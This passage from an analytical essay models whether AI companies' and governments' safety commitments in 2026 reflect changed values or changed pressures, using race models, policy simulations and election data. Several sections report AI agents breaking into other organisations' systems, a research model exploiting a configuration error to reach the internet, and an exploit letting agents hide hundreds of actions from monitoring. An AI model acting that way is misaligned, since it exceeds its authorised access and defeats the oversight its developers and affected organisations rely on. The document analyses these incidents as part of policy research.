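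Some of the change that theorists credit to public argument may come from solitary thought of the kind Rousseau imagined. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a system that helps people think through an issue before they discuss it. More of their change came before the discussion than in a control group, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.044). By the end, the total change was no different between the two groups.

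Organisers also influence the result through their choice of experts and questions. In Switzerland, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university, organised the assembly and provided its main expert speaker. Participants then proposed long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. EPFL's role may have influenced this proposal, but 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

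The 2025 forum on agents had a better safeguard, since outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. But Meta said the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Balanced briefings on those questions would give participants little reason to discuss whether companies should build agents more slowly. That omission may matter more to a forecast of safety investment than bias in the answers.

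### Whether the effects last and who has power

Even a sincere change of mind can fade. Suppose executives leave the forum with D = 1 and lose half of their new concern each year. Safety would be 0.85 at first, 0.83 after one year and 0.81 after two. A survey on the forum's last day would miss this decline. Fishkin uses a better design in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, returning to participants a year later, at the American midterm elections, to study whether deliberation had influenced their votes. Fading matters less if a government passes a lasting law while concern is high, or if deliberation is ongoing. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom.

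Most assemblies can only advise. *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, in The Brussels Times, reports that about 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after discussions that included AI. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which commits it to very little. In the running example, government policy stays the same if participants change their minds but have no weight. Participants may still have some indirect influence if other voters trust them more than they trust politicians or companies.

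In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens leverage through a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of training, the council would select three constitutions, documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts, and Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business.

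If a similar council controlled safety policy and gave citizens half the weight, safety in the running example would rise from 0.80 to 0.86, as long as citizens kept their D of 4. But if the training and discussion lowered their D to 2, the government's D would be 1 and safety would stay at 0.80.

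## Testing fixed and shaped objectives against the record of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government changed their behaviour on safety several times, sometimes within weeks. In the running example, new values, new beliefs and new pressure can all produce the same safety level, so the changes alone do not show what happened to anyone's objective. Four questions help to tell the explanations apart:

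1. Did penalties or rewards change?
2. Did beliefs about risk change?
3. Does the behaviour last when the pressure ends?
4. Did the actor accept a cost that its old objective would not justify?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, a model with fixed objectives may be enough. If the answer to either of the last two is yes, that is evidence that the objective changed. When an actor loosens its safety rules, the fourth question becomes whether it gave up precautions that would still have been worth taking under its old objective, given the new conditions.

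### How the questions work

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1, D = 0) raise their safety from 0.67 to 0.80. Bad press could have caused this by costing them m for each unit of speed. They could have come to believe that the risk is h times as high as they thought. Or D could have risen. With all three included, the equilibrium speed is

x = e/(h(e + 2 + 2D) + 4m)

The table shows how safety would then respond to two later events.

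| What changed | Safety at first | If the bad press ends | If the alarm about risk proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad press, m = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Belief about risk, h = 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Values, D = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the change in values persists through both events. Cheaper safety tools could also have a lasting effect, so a researcher has to rule out that explanation too.

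The fourth question is useful only if the loss is large. Suppose one of the two rivals alone slows down from its original speed of 0.33. A 10% cut lowers its expected payoff by about 0.5%, while a 40% cut lowers it by 10%. The loss from a small cut is slight because the developer was already close to its best speed. A slightly better reputation among job applicants could offset that loss, even for a developer that counts no harm beyond losing the prize. The relevant loss is the one the actor expected, which may differ from the one it incurred.

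A single case rarely shows whether a safety objective is fixed or politically shaped, because one event often changes several things at once. For example, a break-in can lead to lawsuits, new beliefs and new values in the same week. The third question takes time to answer, and a new incident may occur before the pressure from the last one ends.

Suppose a researcher initially considers changed and unchanged values equally likely. If the evidence from one case is 1.5 times as likely under changed values, the probability of changed values rises only from 50% to 60%. Four independent cases of the same strength would raise it to 84%. But the 2026 cases are not independent. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems,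 so all four companies were responding to some of the same news.

Differences in how companies found and disclosed break-ins may still reflect different objectives. According to KTVU, Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. But Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when any company with a similar problem had reason to report it before someone else did.

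### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of AI capability and promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

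Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

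These reasons concern constraints and beliefs, so the answer to both of the first two questions is yes. A fixed-objective explanation also fits the details of the new policy. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company will still delay development when needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It doesn't promise to delay in other situations. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information behaves similarly, becoming safer as its lead grows.

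The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. By the logic of Tan's saviour premium, more fear of a disaster can make a careful developer keener to stay ahead, so dropping the pledge is compatible with D having fallen, stayed the same or risen.

On the shaped-objective reading, Anthropic's priorities shifted towards revenue as it grew, and the argument about competitors came afterwards. The timing gives this some support, since Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and could have kept the pledge until it did. Anthropic replies that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. This is reasonable, because rewriting a safety rule on the day it starts to constrain the company would look much worse.

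Removing the pledge may also have had a delayed effect on values. Anthropic says it had hoped the original policy would act as an "internal forcing function", making safeguards a requirement for launching models and showing a growing workforce that they mattered. If the policy worked that way, staff could gradually come to care less about safety without the pledge, even if nobody cared less when the company removed it.

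The best test would be a period in which Anthropic had a clear lead. If it then delayed a model until it could show that the risk was contained, its objective probably hadn't changed much. If it went ahead without showing this, the shaped reading would be much more plausible. This test is still possible because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, still contains the commitments about competitors. However, Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, and an outsider would need independent evidence about its rivals' models to check that judgment.

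### OpenAI pauses, then resumes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and there was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's risk framework. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

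The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and restarted training on 1 October.

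The shortness of the pause does not answer the third question. OpenAI says it resumed because it had repaired its defences, which in its view had reduced the danger. An actor that had come to care much more about harm might also have resumed at that point. But the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

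The pause is also weak evidence that the company would sacrifice much for safety. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and in the running example, a 3% cut in speed by one of two bitter rivals lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.05%. Shelving a nearly finished model is probably a bigger sacrifice, but a model that acts without authorisation could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a company interested only in profit might shelve it too.

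OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was not giving up its access to money, and the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

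The simplest fixed-objective account is that OpenAI discovered its containment was worse than it had thought, repaired it and resumed work. The best shaped-objective account is that safety researchers gained influence over decisions executives had previously controlled. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the researchers' success in stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was a real change. The stop could also mean that executives still had the final say and had come to believe the warnings.

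OpenAI barred its research models from the internet when training resumed, and its extra monitoring uses about a fifth more computing power. Whether and when OpenAI drops these measures will be more informative than the pause. If it drops them once reporters lose interest, outside pressure probably caused them. If it drops them only after good evidence that its agents no longer try to escape, it had probably revised its beliefs. If it keeps stronger protection than that evidence seems to require, even while a rival is catching up, its values or the influence of its safety staff have probably changed.

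### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The first of his three steps was for every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Staff at AI companies had also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to.

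Amodei says two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Both concern the size of the risk, but he also revised his view of how useful delay would be. He argues that AI systems in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In Gan's terms, the value of a month has risen. A developer whose objective stayed the same could therefore have opposed a slowdown in 2023 and supported one in 2026.

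Rivals responded quickly. Altman said OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and would also admit evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said the company had been discussing the subject for weeks. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

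This support is weak evidence of changed values, since a company gives up almost nothing by saying that everyone should slow down. In the running example, even bitter rivals who count no extra harm would each gain if both slowed down. Amodei similarly says coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Public support for pacing might still make all the companies more willing to slow down if each was going fast only because it expected the others to.

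The promise to admit evaluators is easier to test, because keeping it exposes a company's secrets and mistakes. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with evaluators. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment has not been fully kept, because companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, that suggests the promise was easier to support when it was unclear what companies would have to give up.

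### Whether Anthropic's delay was costly

Amodei's second essay also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. No other company had matched the delay when he announced it, and Anthropic's policy apparently didn't require it, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is more consistent with Anthropic wanting to keep its options open and later becoming more worried than with it having simply stopped caring about safety in February.

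*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making a similar move. These moves probably slowed capabilities work, though by less than if smaller research projects had also stopped.

The developer's loss from the delay depends on the race. If six weeks counts as a 12% cut in a year's speed, the delay lowers the developer's expected payoff by less than 1% in the basic running example. If the chance of winning depends on the squares of the speeds, the loss is about 2%. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, where the highest score always wins, a leader only a month ahead could lose everything by delaying. Amodei calls the delay substantial. Without a good estimate of how much a small lead matters, a modeller can't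 tell whether Anthropic's old objective would have justified the delay.

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a listing that raised $81 billion. The rise weakens the claim that the company made a financial sacrifice, although Amodei may not have expected it and a share price can move for many reasons in one day. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some critics had read Amodei's first essay as marketing even before the listing.

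Anthropic's past behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says it doesn't always do so.

Easier hiring is another possible reward for responsible practices. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in adopting them. This can spread safety measures without changing any executive's values. In the running example, it works like bad press, because a reckless company has to pay more to hire people.

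Staff can also influence a company after joining it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to a political group opposed to strict AI rules after massive pushback from employees. Either staff opinion had gained weight in the company's objective, or Brockman wanted to stop people from leaving. It might be possible to tell which if AI researchers became easier to replace, because a company that only feared resignations would then pay less attention to its staff.

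Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety progress is not good enough by January. An extension after a rival had released a better model would be much stronger evidence of changed values than the original six-week delay, especially if the company's estimate of the risk had stayed the same. If it starts training on time with its safety goals unmet, its fear of falling behind probably outweighed its commitment to the new standard.

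### The White House turns to self-policing

The US government's record in 2026 is less consistent. In June, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In mid-September he rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. Chinese state media also attacked the proposal, which the Global Times called an attempt to curb China's development. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed.

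On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, outside audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the Accord morally binding. But as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, it has no penalties, supervising agency or certification, and it doesn't set detailed standards for what the auditors should test.

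Officials added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, since companies "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January to review compliance.

The fixed-objective reading is fairly strong here. The president still wanted to win the race, but the break-ins had alarmed the public and an election was five weeks away. A voluntary agreement let him respond without slowing anyone down, and Gan's model predicts it will not slow the race. The hotline doesn't require lower enmity either, because it helps both countries avoid a disaster without changing who is ahead. So the answer to the first two questions is again yes, and the answer to the fourth is no.

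The best shaped-objective reading is that officials accepted a responsibility they had previously rejected, and that the Accord will lead to more. The Accord allows for later laws, and Amodei called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, by contrast, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility, according to Basu. The December meeting slightly supports the shaped reading, since officials kept working on the Accord a month after the election.

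The pressure had not ended by then, though. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats had won control of Congress. Their victory gave the administration a new reason to show that voluntary controls could work. The modeller also has to decide whose objective to study. The new Congress may change the government's objective, as in the weighted-sum model, even if the president's priorities stay the same.

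The White House's response to a missed deadline would be a useful test. If a company hired no auditor and the White House did nothing, the Accord was probably meant to calm the public. Punishing the company would be more surprising, because the Accord doesn't provide for it and the administration would have to confront an ally. Another test will come around the start of February 2027, when the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the president then asks for binding rules before Congress forces the issue, that would suggest a change in his objective or his beliefs, but signing a bill only because Congress has the votes to override a veto would not.

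The test of the dialogue with China is whether it survives a dispute over something else, such as trade. If the United States accepted a limit on its own developers in return for a Chinese one, that would be stronger evidence that enmity had lessened. But both governments could agree to this even if enmity were fixed, because they had become more afraid of an accident.

### What the midterm results can and cannot show

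The November midterms were the first general election with large sums on both sides of AI policy. Public First, backed by Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The table uses figures NDTV Profit reported while two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

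| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |
| Share who won | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future looks more successful, but it spent much of its money on candidates who were likely to win anyway. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). According to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), the group entered three competitive races, and it lost all three. Of the three, it spent the most on the race of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina.

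The win rates can be very misleading. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect. A group that backs 17 candidates in evenly matched races should expect 8 or 9 wins, and would get 10 or more about 31% of the time by luck. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates who received none.

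Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a close Democratic primary in June. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million, nearly twice as much, to support him. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore doesn't show that voters rejected stricter AI rules.

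The candidates' party also mattered. Gage found that the Democrats Public First backed won while most of the Republicans it backed lost, in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. She also describes two smaller groups that attacked candidates close to the AI industry and claimed to have succeeded against all 11. Both groups counted Senator Jon Husted, who was defeated, so there were ten targets. Most were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. AI's effect on the results is equally unclear.

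Estimates of the spending vary too. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused groups, based on official filings available on 6 November, while NDTV Profit's figures for the two largest networks alone total at least $117 million. Gage's total counts only reported independent expenditures on federal races, and NDTV Profit's includes a figure supplied by Public First itself. A modeller who used campaign spending to estimate a lobby's weight would get quite different answers from the two sources.

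In the exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit), and 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage). Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise and electricity bills, so these results can't give a value for D, and neither could Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

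In a fixed-objective account of the election, voters' values stayed the same, but they paid more attention to AI and learned about more break-ins. Politicians then gave more weight to voters and less to lobbies. Some candidates backed by Leading the Future behaved this way. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

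On the shaped-objective account, a year of break-ins and disputes over data centres made people less willing to accept harm from AI. NDTV Profit says Americans' concerns grew during the year. But exit polls are taken only once per voter, so they can't show whether values or beliefs changed. Surveying the same voters repeatedly through a year with little AI news could show this. If their concern fades, attention was probably the main cause. If they still want to give up more of AI's benefits than before to avoid the same risk, their values have probably changed.

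New laws would be a poor substitute for such a survey. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, so a minority could block a bill even if most voters and members of Congress came to want one. The absence of a law in 2027 would therefore not show that public values had stayed the same. The votes of members who received industry money would be more informative, especially in safe seats, where members have less to fear from voters.

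Anthropic supported stricter rules on its own industry by giving $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Gage. Self-interest could explain the donation, because in the running example even a developer with D = 0 gains from a rule that slows everyone equally. The donation would be better evidence of changed values if Anthropic kept supporting a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

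## Comparing what the two kinds of model predict for the same policy

The record of 2026 rarely shows whether a company or government came to care more about harm. For some policies this hardly matters, because models with fixed objectives and models with politically shaped ones predict much the same outcome. A modeller can identify these policies by simulating each one in both kinds of model from the same starting point.

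### Three models and five policies

Suppose states A and B both have e = 1 and D = 1, so each has a safety of 0.80 and the chance of a disaster is 20%. The three models below differ only in what happens to D next.

- In the fixed model, D stays at 1.
- In the thermostatic model, next period's D is half of its present value plus 2.5x. It settles at 5x, as in the earlier thermostat, but covers only half the distance each period.
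- In the tipping model, a state's D is 4 if its own safety was at least 0.85 in the previous period, and 1 otherwise. (The earlier version used 0 instead of 1, which would give this model a different starting point.)

Each policy in the table ends once D stops changing. The first figure is the chance of a disaster just before the policy ends, and the second is the chance in the period just after.

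| Policy | Fixed | Thermostatic | Tipping | Does the direction of the after-effect change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety mandate:** both states must keep safety at 0.90 or more | 10%, then 20% | 10%, then 25% | 9%, then 9% | Yes, in both shaped models. The public either relaxes or comes to expect care |
| **Less rivalry:** e falls to 0.5 | 11%, then 20% | 13%, then 23% | 5%, then 9% | Yes, in both, for the same reasons |
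| **Safety subsidy:** each state earns 0.25 per unit of safety | 17%, then 20% | 17%, then 21% | 17%, then 20% | Slightly, in the thermostatic model. The subsidy is too small to tip values |
| **One-sided restraint:** A alone keeps safety at 0.90 | 13%, then 20% | 14%, then 23% | 13%, then 15% | Yes, in both. Only A's values tip |
| **Publicised incident:** people believe AI is 1.5 times as dangerous as it is | 13%, then 20% | 13%, then 20% | 6%, then 9% | Only in the tipping model. Developers slow down enough to keep the thermostat still |

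While a policy lasts, all three models predict that it lowers the risk, and they differ only in how much. Once the policy ends, the fixed model predicts that the risk returns to 20%, the thermostatic model usually predicts a higher risk than that, and the tipping model usually predicts a lower one. So the choice of model matters much more for a policy that a later government might repeal than for one that is likely to stay.

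### Why the after-effects differ

Under the mandate, people in the thermostatic model get used to a low risk and D falls to 0.5. When the mandate ends, the states race harder than they did before it, and the risk rises to 25%, then falls to 21% and back to about 20%. This rebound is not a good argument against the mandate, because a mandate lasting one period would cut the risk by 10 percentage points in that period and add about 3 points in total afterward.

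The tipping model predicts a permanent gain from the same mandate. Van der Ploeg and Venables (2025) describe this kind of policy for climate change in *Green transitions*, using a model in which people like electric cars more when more of their neighbours drive them. In one example, a 20% tax on polluting cars matches the damage they do, but the tax has to reach 31% before the market flips from mostly polluting cars to mostly clean ones. The government can then cut the tax back to 20% and the market stays clean. With a smaller push, the change can start and then stall. An elected government also might not push hard enough, since the parties in Besley and Persson's model tax only current damage.

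A lasting gain in safety would not prove that values had changed, because a model with fixed objectives can also produce one. At the middle hazard levels in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a temporary rule could permanently move two profit-seeking firms from racing to pacing by changing what each expects of its rival.

Reducing rivalry can also have a sudden effect when objectives are fixed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if the winner gains a smaller advantage, a loss of control doesn't have to be as harmful for a mutual pause to be stable. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also widens the range in which a pause is rational, because neither state is sure the race can be won. The running example has no such sudden effect, so it may understate what reducing rivalry could achieve.

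The incident has the same effect in the fixed and thermostatic models because developers slow down enough to bring the risk they perceive back to 20%. They now believe that speed is 1.5 times as dangerous, so they slow from 0.20 to 0.13. The public is then no more worried than before, so D stays at 1. This assumes that the incident changes only beliefs. If it also outraged people and raised D to 2 in both states, the thermostatic model would predict a risk of 14%, then 17%, then 19% as the outrage faded. A strictly fixed model could not include the outrage.

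### What a safety subsidy pays for

The table's subsidy of 0.25 per unit of safety leaves safety at 0.83, just short of the 0.85 at which values tip. Reaching 0.85 would require a subsidy of about 0.42, or 0.67 if D were 0.5. A regulator who didn't know D would therefore find it hard to choose the right subsidy, but a mandate of 0.85 would reach the threshold at either value of D. Van der Ploeg and Venables similarly recommend acting directly on quantities when the tipping point depends on them, because regulators then don't need to guess how people will respond to a price.

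Uncertainty about where the tipping point lies is harder to deal with. In one of their examples, a government expects it to be at a subsidy of about 50%. With a little uncertainty, the best subsidy is 55%, and with somewhat more it is 60%, because a little extra spending makes success much more likely. With still more uncertainty, the best subsidy drops abruptly to 20%, because a good chance of success has become too expensive. A modeller who isn't sure that values have a tipping point at all should probably not recommend an expensive attempt to reach one.

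The table's subsidy rewards effort spent on safety. If a subsidy instead funded research that made AI a fifth less dangerous at any given speed, both states in the running example would speed up from 0.20 to 0.25, and the risk would stay at exactly 20%. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the labs' response cancels only part of the reduction in risk. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%.

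Subsidised computing power is riskier, because developers can use it for either safety or performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model identical developers who buy computing power and divide it between the two. A 1% increase in the power spent on safety raises safety by α%, and a 1% increase in the power spent on performance raises performance by β%. Each 1% of extra performance then lowers safety by θ%. Cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster more likely if

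θ > α/β

and less likely if θ is below that. When safety and performance grow equally fast with computing power, the dividing line is θ = 1.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful. A moderate subsidy can do harm. Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that assign different losses, D, to a disaster. Under many of the values they tried, the regulator does better to subsidize the developer with the lower D, because the more cautious developer gives up less safety under competitive pressure anyway. They tested these claims numerically at a limited number of points but did not prove them. The advice also depends on which developer is more cautious at the time, so a regulator planning a ten-year subsidy should not assume that this will stay the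 same.

### When only one side changes

For one-sided changes, it is useful to work through the case where only A comes to care more about harm. Suppose e = 1 and both states start with D = 0. A state with speed y, facing a rival with speed z, has an expected payoff of

[y − (1 + D)y² − Dz²]/(y + z)

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives its best reply:

(y + z)² = [z + (1 + 2D)z²]/(1 + D)

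Now A's D rises to 1. Writing a and b for the two speeds, the equilibrium has to satisfy both states' conditions:

- for A, (a + b)² = (b + 3b²)/2
- for B, (a + b)² = a + a²

The solution is a = 0.235 and b = 0.304. The chance of a disaster is the sum of each state's chance of winning times its speed, which is (a² + b²)/(a + b), or 0.27.

| Who changes | A's speed | B's speed | A's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
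|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Only A | 0.235 | 0.304 | 44% | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.200 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.20 |

B slows down a little even though its values are the same. If it kept its old speed of 0.333, it would win 59% of the time instead of 50%, so its own carelessness would spoil a victory more often. The loss from a small increase ε in its speed would therefore rise from 0.50ε to 0.59ε, while the gain would fall from 0.50ε to 0.49ε because B would already be ahead. B does better by slowing down until the loss and the gain are equal again, at a speed of 0.304.

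A's change of values achieves about 45% of the reduction in risk that both states would achieve by changing together. In the three-lab model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a single lab that slows to the coordinated pace achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. If a lab slows only slightly, its rivals slow too only when the commercial prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's other business, where N is the number of labs. This condition always holds for two labs, which agrees with the running example, but with three labs the prize must be worth more than three times the other business, and with four labs more than eight times. A modeller who used a two-player race to predict how four companies would respond could therefore get the direction wrong.

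In other fixed models, how well one-sided restraint works depends on how rivals respond. When the risk is high, each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops, so a firm can't count on stopping alone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human players tended to repeat their opponent's last move, which gives some reason to hope that a rival would copy restraint.

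One country's restraint could raise the total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader caps the risk it takes each month, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls but the global chance rises. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most capable, so the follower catches up at a dangerous stage. Setting minimum levels of computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly and has less of this drawback.

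The shaped models add a response from the public. In the table of five policies, A's restraint makes B slow down, so B's public relaxes and B slows by less than the fixed model predicts. In the tipping model, A keeps its new values after the restraint ends, but B's safety only reaches 0.845, just below the threshold of 0.85. A real policy estimate should not depend on a margin this small. If A had held its safety at 0.91 instead of 0.90, B would have reached the threshold too, and the lasting risk would have been 9% instead of 15%.

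### Whether politics can respond in time

If both states start with D = 0 in the thermostatic model, D rises to 0.83 in the next period and 0.95 in the one after. Safety rises from 0.67 to 0.79 and then 0.80. The fixed model, with D = 0 throughout, predicts 0.67 in every period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Average safety, fixed | Average safety, thermostatic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.67 | 0.67 |
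| 2 periods | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 periods | 0.67 | 0.75 |

If the danger is over before the first political response, the two models make the same prediction regardless of how voters' values form. The modeller therefore needs to know the length of a period, which is the time public concern takes to change what governments or developers do.

In the United States, voters elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. New laws can take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

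Published estimates suggest that the most dangerous stage could be shorter than that. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when labs race. The forecasts the paper cites for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. An 18-month takeoff that began in January 2027 would end in July 2028, four months before the next American presidential election.

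Suppose instead that a takeoff is equally likely to begin at any point in the two-year election cycle. A federal election would fall within an 18-month takeoff 75% of the time, and within a 9-month one 38% of the time. If the new Congress then took a year to pass and implement a law, the law would take effect before the takeoff ended in 25% of the 18-month cases and in none of the 9-month ones. In the slow forecasts, several elections could take place during the takeoff.

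The response would also have to come before the worst of the danger. In the 18-month scenario, AI takes about 15 months to make the first half of its progress and 3 months to make the rest. By assumption, three-quarters of the hazard falls in those last 3 months. If voters become alarmed early, this timing helps the case for shaped objectives, because most of the danger is still ahead. A response prompted only by the worst incidents would probably come too late.

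An international pause would give politics more time, but the pause might not last. In Gan's model of such an agreement, computing power keeps growing while both countries hold back, so a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. The agreement stops working once the time left to respond drops below about 7 months, which happens in month 19. On these numbers, an agreement signed just after an American election would fail before the next one, even if neither country's values changed. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32. An election would then take place during the agreement, and a modeller would have to consider how voters felt about the pause.

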